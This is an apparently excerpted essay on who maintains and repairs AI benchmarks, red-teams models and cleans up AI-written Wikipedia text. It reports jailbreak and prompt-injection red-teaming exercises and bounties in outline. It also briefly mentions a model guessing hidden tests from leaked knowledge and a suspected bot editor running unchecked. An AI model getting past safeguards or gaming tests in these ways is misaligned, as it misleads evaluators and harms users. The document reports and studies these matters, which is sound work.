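Chatbot Arena, which researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, started in 2023, scores models by visitors' votes instead of an answer key. A visitor asks a question, gets answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one. The site then reveals which models wrote them. It ranks models from these votes using essentially the same formula that developers use for preference data, so a model's lead over a rival predicts how often people will prefer its answers.

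Visitors supply both the questions and the judgements, which keeps the test up to date at almost no cost to its operators. Nobody pays them, so they count as volunteers, though they get to use expensive models for free. In 2025 the project became a company, raised money from investors and began selling evaluations to AI developers. This makes it a clear example of what Benkler calls firm-hosted peer production.

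That year a paper called *The Leaderboard Illusion* accused the site of favoring large developers. Several of the paper's authors worked at Cohere, which had its own models in the ranking. The paper objected that a few companies could privately test many versions of a model and publish only the best result, and that those companies also received more of the visitors' data. The site's operators replied that any developer could submit more versions, and that it was not unfair to the others if some did.

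A company that tests several versions of a model and publishes the top scorer benefits partly from luck. If it tests ten equally good versions, and each score has a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest score will be about 15 points too high on average. Giving everyone the same right to test doesn't remove this advantage for those who use it, although the error shrinks as new votes come in on the published version. The company also benefits from picking the version that Arena's visitors like best, and more votes don't remove that advantage. This is fair enough if the ranking is presented only as a measure of what those visitors like, but it is a problem if people read it as a measure of accuracy, since voters often can't tell whether an answer is right.

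Models can also do the voting. Artificial Analysis ranks models' work on simulated office projects partly by having a language model from a panel of three compare pairs of submissions. This replaces the volunteers' votes, but the judges lack the volunteers' independence because they come from the same companies whose models are competing.

### Wrong answers in Humanity's Last Exam

Reviewers of Humanity's Last Exam did not have to verify every solution in full. FutureHouse, a nonprofit research lab that builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, tried the biology and chemistry questions on its own agent and noticed mistakes in the exam. It then had experts check the answers with help from AI. *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers* quotes FutureHouse's finding that published research directly conflicted with the answers to 29% (± 3.7 points) of the text-only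 questions in those subjects. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that FutureHouse also released a smaller, vetted set of questions.

FutureHouse blamed the way the benchmark rewarded contributors, and a rough calculation supports this. Suppose 3% of the 70,000 attempts had a wrong official answer. Nearly all of those 2,100 would pass the filter, because a model that answered correctly would be marked wrong. They would make up 16% of the 13,000 questions that passed. A filter that keeps only questions models get "wrong" collects mistakes along with hard questions, so the human review afterwards needs to be unusually strict.

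Before release, the organizers had recruited students from leading American universities to solve two samples of 200 questions each, and had removed or revised similar questions after the first round. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* gives a final estimate that experts disagree with 15.4% of the public answers. In reply to FutureHouse, it reports a separate peer review of biology, chemistry and health questions, which found about 18% disagreement. Counting a question as flawed if even one reviewer objected raised this to 25%, close to FutureHouse's figure. Much of the dispute is therefore about how many experts must object before a question counts as flawed.

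The organizers also point out that some answers come from contributors' own laboratory experience, which an outsider can't look up. This reasonably explains why reviewers disagree, but it doesn't justify the questions very well. If only the contributor can confirm an answer, then when a model is marked wrong, the mistake may be the model's or the contributor's.

*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is a larger audit by researchers at Alibaba, a Chinese company whose models are scored on the exam. It covers all 2,500 questions. Outside experts judged each question and answer, several models attempted it eight times, and Alibaba's own reviewers made the final decision. The reviewers approved 668 questions unchanged. Two teams of experts separately proposed repairs for others, which produced 1,143 revised questions. Zhai and colleagues classed the remaining 689 as "uncertain" and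 published them with labels for the kind of expert each one needs, hoping that the wider community would resolve them.

A question could fail to win approval because it was ambiguous or because nobody available could settle it, and the repair work covered only subjects where experts can check one another, so the 73% figure is not the share of the exam that was wrong. Eight models scored 7 to 10 points higher on the new version, and 30 to 40 points higher on questions where the original wording or answer was wrong.

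Errors like these mattered less when the exam came out and the best models scored about 8%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Fable 5.2 scored 74.2% with tools. If roughly 15% of the official answers are wrong, a perfect model would score only about 85%, so errors in the answer key now account for much of the gap between the best models and full marks.

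The exam has since been cut down to HLE-Diamond, which Artificial Analysis' *AI Model Evaluations* describes as a "refined and updated" set of 1,000 questions, half of which test reasoning and half knowledge. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68% on this set, according to the company's October 2026 announcement of the fifth version of its index. The organizers have also promised HLE-Rolling, a version they will update regularly with corrections and new questions.

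### Broken tests and leaked answers in SWE-bench

Maintainers had approved SWE-bench's answers, but many of its tasks were still faulty. *SWT-Bench* found that in 311 of the 2,294 tasks, the original fix either couldn't run without errors or didn't reliably pass its own tests. *Beyond Final Code* (2025), a study of why AI agents fail, came across other faults by accident, in three tasks that eight agents had all failed for the same reason. In one, every agent had passed all the tests and the benchmark had still marked them wrong. By reporting the faults on GitHub, the researchers did for SWE-bench what Grosse did for Django. SWE-bench's maintainers confirmed all three and had fixed one by the time the paper was ready.

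OpenAI organized a more systematic cleanup in 2024. Three software engineers reviewed each of 1,699 tasks, and OpenAI kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. About 18 months later, when scores were rising more slowly, it audited 138 tasks in the set that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task. OpenAI reported serious flaws in 59.4% of them, or about 82 tasks, which is 16% of the benchmark. The share is presumably much lower among the 362 unaudited tasks, since o3 could solve those.

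The most common flaw was that tests accepted only one way of writing the fix. One task is to add type hint support to pylint, a tool that checks Python code. Its tests require a function named `get_annotation`, but that name isn't in the task description, so a good solution that uses another name fails. Other tests check for fixes that the task description leaves out. One pull request to sympy, a mathematics library, fixed three problems, but the benchmark's description covers only one. Models fixed that one and failed the tests for the other two.

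Neither pull request was bad work. The pylint author had written the function and could reasonably test it by name. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* explains that people wrote these issues and tests to work with one another, often over a long discussion, so an issue and its tests don't always fit together as an exam question. This is a general drawback of relying on contributions made for other purposes. Their origin makes them realistic, but it also means someone has to check whether they work as exam questions.

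The flawed tasks also helped reveal the leaked answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them required a setting called `edit_only`, which wasn't clear from the description. In its reasoning, the model identified `edit_only` as a setting added in about Django 4.1 and predicted that hidden tests would probably check for it. It had apparently learned about the setting from Django's release notes, where the project's contributors describe changes for users.

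OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026 and recommended a harder successor, SWE-bench Pro. The best models' pass rate on SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and OpenAI audited that benchmark too. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks for review. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of them broken, while engineers, with five assigned to each task, judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks overall were broken and withdrew its recommendation. It now wants experienced developers to write tests specifically for models.

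Some researchers still build on SWE-bench Verified. *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (May 2026) uses GitHub issues that people have checked in a similar way. *Knowledge-Centric Automated Issue Resolution* (November 2026), a survey, lists several descendants that cover other programming languages, problems that include images, and adding new features.

### Would a maintainer accept the fix?

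A pull request has to pass a maintainer's review of the code as well as the tests. To compare the two standards, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had four active maintainers from three of SWE-bench's projects review 296 AI-written fixes for SWE-bench Verified tasks (*Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main*, 2026). The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each fix. METR paid them by the hour, with a bonus if their peers rated the reviews highly.

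The maintainers also reviewed 47 original human fixes that the projects had accepted, and approved only 68%. METR scaled the models' scores to this rate, so a model whose fixes were approved 34% of the time would score 50%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written fixes that passed the tests. On average, the models scored 24 percentage points lower under maintainer review than on the tests. Some AI-written fixes had poor style or ignored the project's conventions, while others broke unrelated code or didn't solve the problem.

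The comparison puts the models at some disadvantage, because they had one try, whereas a human contributor can usually respond to a reviewer's comments. METR says that better instructions might solve many of the problems. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so the gap may well have changed. The maintainers also worked without their usual automatic checks.

One of METR's smaller results seems to conflict with OpenAI's audit. For 27 tasks, maintainers also reviewed AI-written fixes that had failed the tests, and they would have accepted a fix in only one case. If tests reject correct work as often as the audit suggests, the maintainers should have accepted more. But OpenAI deliberately chose tasks that a strong model kept failing, which are more likely to have bad tests. METR's maintainers could also reject a working fix because its code was messy.

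SWE-bench captured only the part of a maintainer's judgement that a computer can rerun as tests. METR had to pay maintainers for the rest. FrontierCode 2.0, a newer benchmark from the company Cognition, tries to include more of that judgement. It has 132 tasks in real open-source projects and, according to Artificial Analysis, grades models on whether a maintainer would accept the change. The grading combines tests with a list of criteria that a language model applies, so no maintainer has to read each submission.

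### The software that runs the tests

Two laboratories can give the same model different scores on the same questions if they word the instructions or extract the answers differently. Evaluation harnesses prevent this by storing the instructions, extraction method and scoring rule for many benchmarks in one program.

The best-known collection of tests is the LM Evaluation Harness from EleutherAI, which began as an online group of volunteers and later became a nonprofit with paid staff. *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (Linåker, Osborne and colleagues, 2025) cites it as an example of community-led development. Inspect Evals is a similar collection for Inspect, the testing software of the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. Outsiders can contribute tests, but the institute and its partner organizations pay people to maintain the collection. Both projects combine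 paid and unpaid work, and there is no public count of the hours spent on either kind.

Small details in such collections go out of date. On the UK AI Security Institute's Inspect Evals site, the page for *Humanity's Last Exam* gives the number of questions as 3,000, although the final version has 2,500. This is harmless as long as the program loads the right questions, but someone has to notice such errors.

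### How much of the repair work is unpaid?

For Humanity's Last Exam and the SWE-bench family, most of the checking that anyone has documented came from organizations with staff or recruited reviewers.

| Check | Who did the checking | What they covered |
|---|---|---|
| First screening for SWE-bench Verified, from OpenAI | Software engineers, three per task | 1,699 tasks |
| Later audit of SWE-bench Verified, from OpenAI | Software engineers, at least six per task | 138 tasks |
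| Audit of SWE-bench Pro, from OpenAI | Software engineers, five per task, plus AI agents and a researcher | 286 flagged tasks out of 731 |
| Bug reports in *Beyond Final Code* | Researchers who used the benchmark | 3 tasks |
| Organizers' audits in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* | Recruited students | 400 questions |
| *HLE-Verified*, from Zhai and colleagues | Outside experts, models and company reviewers | 2,500 questions |

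OpenAI's three efforts alone involved more than 7,300 separate reviews by engineers. OpenAI doesn't state what it paid them, but it seems unlikely that so many people worked for free. Zhai and colleagues call their outside experts "suppliers", which also suggests a contract. Paid reviewers have probably done well over half of the repair work on these benchmarks, measured in hours.

Unpaid people seem to matter more for noticing problems. Zhai and colleagues began their audit because independent and community-led reviews had already found some. The organizers of Humanity's Last Exam invited the public to report errors, checked each report by hand and consulted the question's author where necessary. They called this a "bug bounty", but their paper doesn't give the number of reports or the rewards. Authors who defended or corrected a question months later were presumably not paid for doing so.

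These are also two of the most famous benchmarks, and large companies had commercial reasons to fix them. A small test of Burmese grammar, for example, has no such sponsor. Its upkeep falls to whoever wrote it, often a student who has since moved on, and to users who report mistakes. Nobody has counted that work, and many benchmarks may get no upkeep at all.

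## How much red-teaming is done by unpaid people?

Nobody has measured how much red-teaming is unpaid. Red-teamers try to make a model fail or misbehave, looking for faults that benchmarks miss because nobody thought to test for them. Some do it for a salary, and others for prizes, research or fun. Hobbyists did a lot of it when chatbots were new. However, most of the organized exercises that researchers have been able to classify offer money, often only to a few winners.

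### Hobbyists

When OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, people began posting screenshots of it doing things it was supposed to refuse to do. Inie, Stray and Derczynski interviewed 28 of these people for *Summon a Demon and Bind It* (2023), starting with the most active online and asking each to suggest others. They included professors, security testers, an artist and someone who did inventory at a cannabis farm.

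Most of them did it on their own time, mainly because they enjoyed it. One asked, "Does it need a purpose? It's just fun!" Many also worried about harm, and one wanted the public to see that the models' safeguards would fail against a clever opponent. Some liked the attention on social media, and one hoped to be hired to do it. Benkler found the same mix of motives in peer production. A chatbot's absurd answer posted just to amuse friends is closer to a by-product contribution than a purpose-made one.

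Developers benefited from these posts. According to Inie and colleagues, a few very active people built public collections of examples, which developers used because they urgently needed their own red-teamers. One interviewee on a professional team had first used methods from academic research, then started over and learned from what people were doing on Twitter.

The amount of this work is hard to estimate because most interviewees kept no systematic records, and much of what the community knew was in scattered screenshots. One interviewee put the core group at no more than a dozen people on Twitter. The interviews date from December 2022 and January 2023, when companies had hardly any professional red teams for language models, so they can't show how much developers rely on hobbyists now.

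### Public events

In August 2023, 2,244 people tested eight companies' language models at DEF CON, a hacker conference in Las Vegas. In a White House statement, *Red Teaming Large Language Models to Identify Novel AI Risks*, Mislove (2023) called the event the first public one of its kind. The conference's AI Village and two nonprofits, SeedAI and Humane Intelligence, organized it. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were among the companies that supplied models, according to NVIDIA's *Strength in Numbers*.

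KQED reported that participants earned 20 points for getting a model to make false claims about a historical political figure and 50 for getting it to show bias against a group of people. The organizers wanted testers who use AI differently from the people who build it, and SeedAI flew in 220 students from 18 states.

Business Wire's *More Than 2200 Participants Exchange More Than 165000 Messages* reports 164,208 messages in 17,469 conversations, or about 73 messages per person. If each person spent an hour, which is a guess, the event produced about 2,200 hours of testing.

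CyberScoop reported that the event exposed wide gaps in the models' safeguards. Humane Intelligence later published an analysis, some of whose authors worked at Cohere and Google, which both had models in the exercise. OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* includes an extract in which the authors call their work independent but explain that partners from companies, government and civil society reviewed the report in advance. The published findings make the exercise better documented than most, but it is still hard to trace a later change in any model to a conversation at the event.

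The task at the 2024 event was more useful to developers. CSET's *How I Won DEF CON’s Generative AI Red-Teaming Challenge* explains that participants looked for flaws missing from the model card, a developer's summary of what its model is supposed to do. Evidence that this summary is wrong is harder for a developer to dismiss than one odd answer. The best submission won a grand prize.

Governments have also organized public exercises. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) describes an online pilot in 2024 with the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Any adult living in the United States could join, and 457 people enrolled. They tried to make a meal planner give harmful advice, a travel planner get its facts wrong and a film guide reveal spoilers. The organizers picked testers from the 30 highest scorers for an in-person event. Four companies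 or other model owners had submitted their systems to that event.

A third exercise, run with Singapore's government, looked for cultural bias in nine countries and languages. It produced data for new benchmarks and identified problems that the government was following up, so someone clearly did use these results. Kennedy and colleagues conclude that most countries or regions developing AI could run such exercises. Several of these researchers helped organize the three exercises, so they are not neutral.

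### Prizes and bounties

Companies can get many more hours from far fewer people by offering money. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* describes a bounty program to test an early version of a filter that blocks dangerous scientific information, such as help with biological weapons. The 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more on it over two months, or about 16 hours each. That time would have cost almost $250,000 at the $82.26 an hour that the Django Software Foundation offered its contractor.

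In the public challenge that followed, 339 people took part in more than 300,000 chats, and four teams shared $55,000, according to HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*. That averages $162 per participant, but unless the winning teams were very large, most participants got nothing.

Their work was clearly useful to the developer. HackerOne, which runs bounty programs for other companies, says the purpose was to test and validate the filter. By May 2025, Anthropic was inviting people to test the filter on Claude Opus 4, then a new model, according to an update to *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025).

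Several developers can also share a competition. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on one sponsored by the UK AI Security Institute and leading AI companies, in which 464 participants had 271,588 chats with 13 models. That is an average of 585 chats each, so a few hundred committed people can do a lot of testing.

Permanent bounty programs pay only for the kinds of fault the company lists. OpenAI (2026) opened a public program for safety problems in March 2026. It covers, for example, an outsider taking control of a user's AI agent, if the problem occurs at least half the time. It excludes jailbreaks, in which a user gets a model to ignore its restrictions, and OpenAI gives rude language as an example of a result that earns nothing. Many of the hobbyists of 2022 would therefore have gone unpaid under this program too.

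OpenAI pays for some jailbreaks through private programs. In July 2026, it doubled its top reward for a jailbreak that defeats its biological safeguards, from $25,000 to $50,000. Researchers must apply and sign a nondisclosure agreement, which presumably gives the company a lot of control over what they can publish. A hobbyist who posts a jailbreak online gives up the reward but can share the details freely.

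Google had paid more than $430,000 for reports about its AI products in roughly two years, according to TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties*. That would probably pay for only one or two security engineers over the same period. Google also admitted that it hadn't always been clear which AI problems qualified for a reward.

### Testing without permission

Academics who test commercial models often do so as part of their university jobs, so they aren't volunteers, even though the developer gets the results free. Getting permission to test the models has been a bigger problem for these researchers than pay.

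Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, found that leading companies' terms of service prohibited independent testing for most sensitive flaws. Some researchers had lost their accounts without warning or a chance to appeal. Others feared lawsuits, chose less sensitive topics or shared their findings only with close contacts. Companies had research access programs, but knowing an employee seemed to help people get in. Much of this evidence came from informal discussions among the authors and their colleagues, so it doesn't show how common these problems are.

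Longpre and colleagues proposed two protections. Under a legal safe harbor, a company would promise not to take legal action over good-faith research that followed its rules for reporting flaws. Under a technical safe harbor, it would also protect researchers' accounts from suspension. Protecting accounts is difficult because a researcher checking whether a chatbot will help a criminal may type the same thing as a criminal. A university or nonprofit could help by vouching for researchers in advance, or the company could offer a proper appeal after suspending an account.

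Even a researcher who has permission may not know where to send a finding. Longpre and colleagues noted that reporting procedures, and the chance of a reply, varied widely between companies. Ordinary software has a shared catalog, the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures program, which gives each security flaw one identification number. A similar catalog for AI would let a researcher report a fault once, even if it affected several companies' models. But someone would have to check the reports and keep dangerous details private until developers had fixed the problem.

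*A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, 2024) pointed out that US protections for AI safety research have lagged behind those for security research. In 2022, the Justice Department announced that it would no longer prosecute good-faith security research under the main US anti-hacking law. HackerOne (2026) introduced a standard set of legal protections that companies can offer people who test AI systems. CyberScoop reported that they also cover research into unintended behavior that isn't a conventional security flaw. These protections provide much of the legal half of the proposal, but only where companies choose to adopt them.

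Getting permission to test companies' models is still difficult. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, emailed major companies to ask for it and received no replies. They mainly tested models that anyone can download instead.

### Have professionals and software taken over?

Feffer and colleagues also come closest to measuring the volunteer share. They collected 228 published accounts of red-teaming, 190 about automated methods and 38 about work by people. They could classify the incentives in 14 of the 38. Twelve of those offered money and two did not.

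These figures suggest that unpaid, manual red-teaming is now a small part of what gets published. They don't measure its share of the work, since an account of an exercise with ten people counts as much as one with a thousand. "Offered money" can also mean a prize that most entrants didn't win. Hobbyists who only post a screenshot are unlikely to appear in such a collection.

Automation seems to work well. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (2025) found that attempts that used automation succeeded 69.5% of the time in challenges on the Crucible platform, compared with 47.6% for manual attempts. Only 3–5% of users automated anything. They were probably more skilled to begin with, which would explain some of the gap. The challenges also had set goals, and software may be less good at finding kinds of faults it wasn't set up to look for.

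Automated red-teaming can also be unpaid. A hobbyist who spends a weekend writing a program to test a chatbot is still a volunteer, and may do more testing than dozens of people typing by hand. *Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming* (2025) argues that software should support human testers rather than replace them, partly because people need practice to develop their skills. That argument is reasonable, but it also applies to paid testers.

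Professionals very probably do most of the red-teaming, though there is no count to confirm it. Kennedy and colleagues, who want more public participation, acknowledge that most of the people able to red-team on a large scale work for AI companies. Some outside evaluators now work inside those companies too. An employee can spend all year testing a model, including before its release, while most of the public events lasted days or weeks. Developers could settle much of the question by publishing how many confirmed faults came from employees, contractors, bounty hunters and unsolicited reports.

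### Collecting reports of harm

Volunteers also help record what goes wrong once AI systems are in use. The AI Incident Database, which opened to the public in November 2020, accepts reports from anyone. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024) explain in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* that its editors rely mainly on public sources such as news articles and legal allegations. The editors look for alleged harm or near harm involving an AI system, whether to people, property or the environment. One incident may have many reports.

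Deciding what counts as one incident can be difficult. In the Netherlands, authorities wrongly accused families of childcare benefit fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. An editor could record this as one incident or as a separate incident for each family. The Mozilla Foundation describes how staff and volunteers debated whether an AI-generated picture of the Pope in a designer puffer jacket, a joke that fooled thousands of people, was a harm.

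By November 2025 the database had more than 1,200 incidents, according to VCU's *The AI Incident Database* (2025). Many people have contributed, including 96 named submitters by 2024, but a few people do most of the work. The AI Incident Database credits its lead editor, Daniel Atherton, with 3,336 reports, more than three times the total from anonymous contributors. It lists only two current incident editors. Its website doesn't state who is paid, but it describes Atherton as working with "volunteer contributors", which suggests he isn't a volunteer.

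Detailed analysis has also lagged behind collection. In 2024, when more than 750 incidents had been collected, one system for classifying harms covered 214 and another for classifying technical causes covered 188. The harm system was partly meant as a demonstration, so its designers may never have intended it to cover every incident.

Grants and institutional support have paid for much of this work. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker, recommended a $100,000 grant to maintain the database. The nonprofit UL Research Institutes became a partner, and its staff include several of the engineers who build the site.

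McGregor (2026), in *Funding the AIID*, reports that the AI Incident Database had more than 400,000 active users in 2025, including central banks and companies. The user count shows that people consult the database, but not whether any developer has changed a product because of an entry. In November 2025 alone, the site transferred enough data for nearly 80,000 complete copies, and McGregor wonders whether AI agents caused some of the traffic. Hosting costs rose the next month. He is now seeking sponsors among companies that sell advice and software for managing AI risk, and offers them "direct input into the development of the database". Sponsorship could provide steadier funding than grants, but it would also give influence over the database to businesses with a commercial interest in what counts as an incident.

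## Is AI-written text wearing out Wikipedia editors and forum moderators?

Since ChatGPT came out in late 2022, Wikipedia editors and forum moderators have also had to work out whether a machine wrote what they are reading. Unlike people who test chatbots or report AI incidents, most of them did not volunteer to look for AI's faults. The checking has clearly added to their work, and many say it is exhausting. But nobody has counted the extra hours, and English Wikipedia was losing administrators long before chatbots arrived.

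### A beetle with the wrong sources

The English Wikipedia article on the beetle *Estola albosignata* contained passages that a language model had written, with citations to works in German and French. The works existed but were off-topic, and the French one was about a different organism. The case comes from the home page of WikiProject AI Cleanup, a group of volunteer editors that formed in 2023 to find and fix such text. 林 (2026) cites it in *維基百科志工清理AI文章，偵測後仍要逐項查來源* and describes how the group works.

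Editors checking for AI-written text usually start with the prose. A leftover phrase such as "Up to my last training update" is almost conclusive. The word "moreover", curly quotation marks and repeated descriptions of scenery as "breathtaking" are weaker signs, because people write like that too. The editors' published list of signs is advice, not policy.

They also look at who added the text. The WikiBlame tool can find the edit that introduced a passage, and the group's guide suggests checking the same editor's other recent additions, since someone who pasted in one bad paragraph may well have pasted in more. The editor may also be a bot. *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* (Adair, 2026) reports that a suspected bot named TomWikiAssist wrote several articles and edited other pages in early March 2026. Ellia Lebleu, who co-founded the cleanup group, said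 that an AI agent "can just run wild 24 hours per day".

Opening each source and looking for the claim takes the most time. For the beetle article, someone had to know enough French to notice that the source was about the wrong creature. The guide then recommends talking to whoever added the text, explaining the rules and, if in doubt, asking whether they used AI. An editor who can't finish a cleanup alone can take it to a public noticeboard for AI problems. Editors can remove the bad passages from an article that is mostly sound, or propose deleting a page if a machine wrote all of it.

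### Why checking takes longer than writing

Invented citations are fairly easy to catch, because nobody can find the book or article, but they seem to be a minor part of the problem. Wiki Education, a nonprofit that teaches students and academics to edit Wikipedia, ran 3,078 new articles from its programs through Pangram, a commercial tool for detecting AI-written text. Pangram flagged 178. According to *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing* (2026), few of these had invented citations. More often, a plausible sentence cited a real source that didn't support it. In most of the flagged articles, nearly every cited sentence had this problem.

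Sage Ross, Wiki Education's chief technology officer, said that current models can produce accurate facts and suggest relevant sources, but that linking a particular claim to a particular source "is where AI usually completely breaks down". In Wiki Education's *Wikipedia in the age of generative AI* (2026), Ross adds that editors used to decide how far to trust a newcomer partly by whether the writing was coherent and showed some knowledge of the subject. A chatbot's text looks competent whether or not the person who pasted it knows the subject.

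Suppose a chatbot takes a minute to write an article with 20 citations, and an editor needs five minutes to find and read each source, or 100 minutes for all of them. If 18 of the citations are bad, the editor can stop early, because two picked at random will include a bad one 99.5% of the time. If only four are bad, five random checks will miss all of them 28% of the time, and finding all four could mean checking nearly every source. Approving a decent article therefore takes much longer than rejecting a terrible one. As chatbots improve, their articles will do less harm, but editors may spend more time on each error they find.

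An editor who finds a bad citation still has to decide what to do with the claim. They can look for a better source, which may take longer than the original check, or delete a claim that might be true. Wiki Education's staff moved some articles back to draft pages, cut others down to a few sentences and recommended deleting those that were beyond repair. The staff are paid, but volunteers on the rest of Wikipedia have to make the same choices.

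Wiki Education now makes the writer do more of the checking. When Pangram flags text in a live article, staff remove it and ask the participant to quote the supporting passage for every claim, according to *Generative AI and Wikipedia* (2026). The text can go back if the participant can do this. The request is fair, since people are supposed to have read the sources they cite. It probably works better with students, who have a professor and a grade to think about, than with strangers who paste in an advertisement and don't return.

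AI-written text can also reach Wikipedia through sources that honest editors cite. The French news site Next identified about 20,000 French-language news sites as largely AI-generated. More than 30,000 references on Wikipedia lead to 2,187 of them, according to LaLIST's *Sites d'infos générés par IA* (2026). Opening the source doesn't help much, because it may well contain the claim even if nobody checked it before publication. *IA et faux médias* (Truong, 2026) reports that Wikimédia France and Next were working together on a moderation tool aimed at such sites. A shared list of bad sites would at least save each editor from investigating them separately, though someone would have to keep it up to date.

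### How much of the new text is AI-written?

In *The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia* (2024), Brooks, Eggert and Peskoff tried to estimate the minimum share of new articles that were AI-generated. They set two detectors, the commercial GPTZero and the open-source Binoculars, to wrongly flag about 1% of articles from before the chatbot era. The detectors flagged about 5% of some 3,000 English articles created in August 2024 as AI-generated.

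The true share of AI-written articles may be above or below the 5% flagged, depending on the detector's errors. If *a* is the true share, *s* the share of AI-written articles that the detector catches and *e* the share of human-written articles that it wrongly flags, then the flagged share is *f* = *sa* + *e*(1 − *a*), so *a* = (*f* − *e*) / (*s* − *e*). With *f* at 5% and *e* at 1%, the true share is about 4% if the detector catches every AI-written article and about 8% if it catches half. In both cases, a person wrote about one in five of the flagged articles. These false flags matter little for an estimate of the total, but a flag would be a poor basis for accusing an individual editor.

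Wiki Education's 178 flagged articles are 5.8% of its sample. The sample includes articles from 2022, before most people had access to a chatbot, so the share in later years must have been higher. In its program for university students, the flagged share of new text peaked in spring 2025. It fell to just over 10% after the organization began warning participants that autumn, though most of the flagged text was in drafts and exercises and had never been in a live article.

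Pangram seems to rarely mistake human writing for AI-written text, at least with this kind of writing. Ross ran years of old student work through it, and it flagged nothing from before ChatGPT's release. Even if it wrongly flagged none of 600 articles, its true error rate could still be as high as about 0.5%. Pangram's maker also profits when people worry about AI-written text, and its chief executive appeared on Wiki Education's panel, although Wiki Education did the test itself. How much AI-written text Pangram misses is unknown. The fall among students could partly reflect students hiding AI use better, including with "humanizer" programs that rewrite a chatbot's prose to avoid detection.

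A detector can also correctly identify AI-written text but lead to the wrong person being blamed for it. Whitney Lew James, who teaches writing at Notre Dame, found that some students had been flagged because of AI-written passages already in the Wikipedia articles they were editing.

The finding about bad citations lacks a control group. A commenter on Hacker News, a technology forum where ColinWright (2026) had shared *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing*, objected that Wikipedia has always had citations that don't support the text, and that Wiki Education had investigated only the flagged articles. Ordinary articles probably don't fail on nearly every cited sentence, but we can only guess how much better they do.

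The effect looks much smaller for Wikipedia as a whole. In *Wikipedia in the Era of LLMs*, Huang and colleagues (2026) estimate the influence of language models at about 1% in certain categories of article. This is compatible with higher figures for new pages, since people wrote most of the encyclopedia before chatbots existed. Editors who review new pages encounter AI-written text more often than typical readers do.

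### Rules that make deletion cheaper

English Wikipedia's editors have responded mainly by making AI-written text easier to remove. In August 2025, they agreed that an administrator could quickly delete a page with clear signs that someone had published AI-written text without reviewing it. An ordinary deletion discussion can leave the page up for a week. 404 Media's *Wikipedia Editors Adopt 'Speedy Deletion' Policy for AI Slop Articles* quotes the argument that quickly generating "a lot of bogus content" is a problem unless editors can delete it just as quickly.

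The evidence has to be strong, however. As 林 explains, it can be a leftover chatbot reply, strange technical markings, or citations that don't exist or make no sense. Editors have to rule out innocent causes such as typos and dead links, and neither a single faulty citation nor a high detector score is enough by itself. The page's creator can object, and ask for a review after the deletion.

The speedy deletion rule saves the most time on the crudest slop. It would have helped less with the beetle article, because its sources were real and someone had to open them to find the problem. Lebleu called speedy deletion a "band-aid" soon after editors adopted it.

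Rules about writing with AI came later. Under a guideline of November 24, 2025, which Willison (2025) quotes, editors were not to use language models to create new articles "from scratch", but they could still use them to expand existing ones. On March 20, 2026, editors replaced this guideline with a ban on using language models to generate or rewrite article text. Adair reports overwhelming support among more than 40 editors, and Quartz's *Wikipedia editors ban AI generated articles* gives the vote as 40 to 2. The voters were a small share of Wikipedia's tens of thousands of contributors, though the people who join such discussions are probably often the ones who do the cleanup.

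There are two exceptions. Editors can accept a model's suggestions for improving their own prose, as long as they review them and the model adds no content. They can also use AI to translate articles from other languages if they know the source language well enough to check the result.

Under the ban, an editor can object to a passage because a chatbot wrote it, without proving any of it wrong. That could save a lot of time, unless people disagree about where the text came from. Then they have to argue about authorship instead of facts, which is often harder to settle. Penalizing an editor requires evidence beyond writing style, so someone still has to check the citations or the editing history.

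The translation exception has caused trouble too. 404 Media's *AI translations are adding hallucinations to Wikipedia articles* describes OKA, an organization that relied mostly on cheap contractors in poorer countries. OKA told them to copy the opening of an article into Gemini or ChatGPT and consider the suggested improvements, but not to change the content without checking it. Errors got through anyway, and unpaid editors had to investigate the paid contractors' text.

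Each language edition makes its own rules. Spanish Wikipedia also bans using language models to create or expand articles, but lacks the detailed exceptions, according to Tech Newsday's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated content in articles, allows limited editing use*. Chinese Wikipedia started an AI cleanup project in September 2026, and the project's page was still a placeholder a month later. Smaller editions may have no editors available for such a project.

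Software now catches some AI-written text before it reaches reviewers. Since September 24, 2026, English Wikipedia's visual editor, which displays a page much as readers see it, has detected longer passages copied directly from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Copilot or DeepSeek by using hidden information copied with the text. It prompts users to remove the passage or give a reason for keeping it, and volunteers don't have to clean up text that is removed before publication. Other language editions got the tool two weeks later. It doesn't work if the hidden information is missing or if someone edits the page's underlying code instead, and it doesn't check whether the sources support the text.

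### What AI does well on Wikipedia

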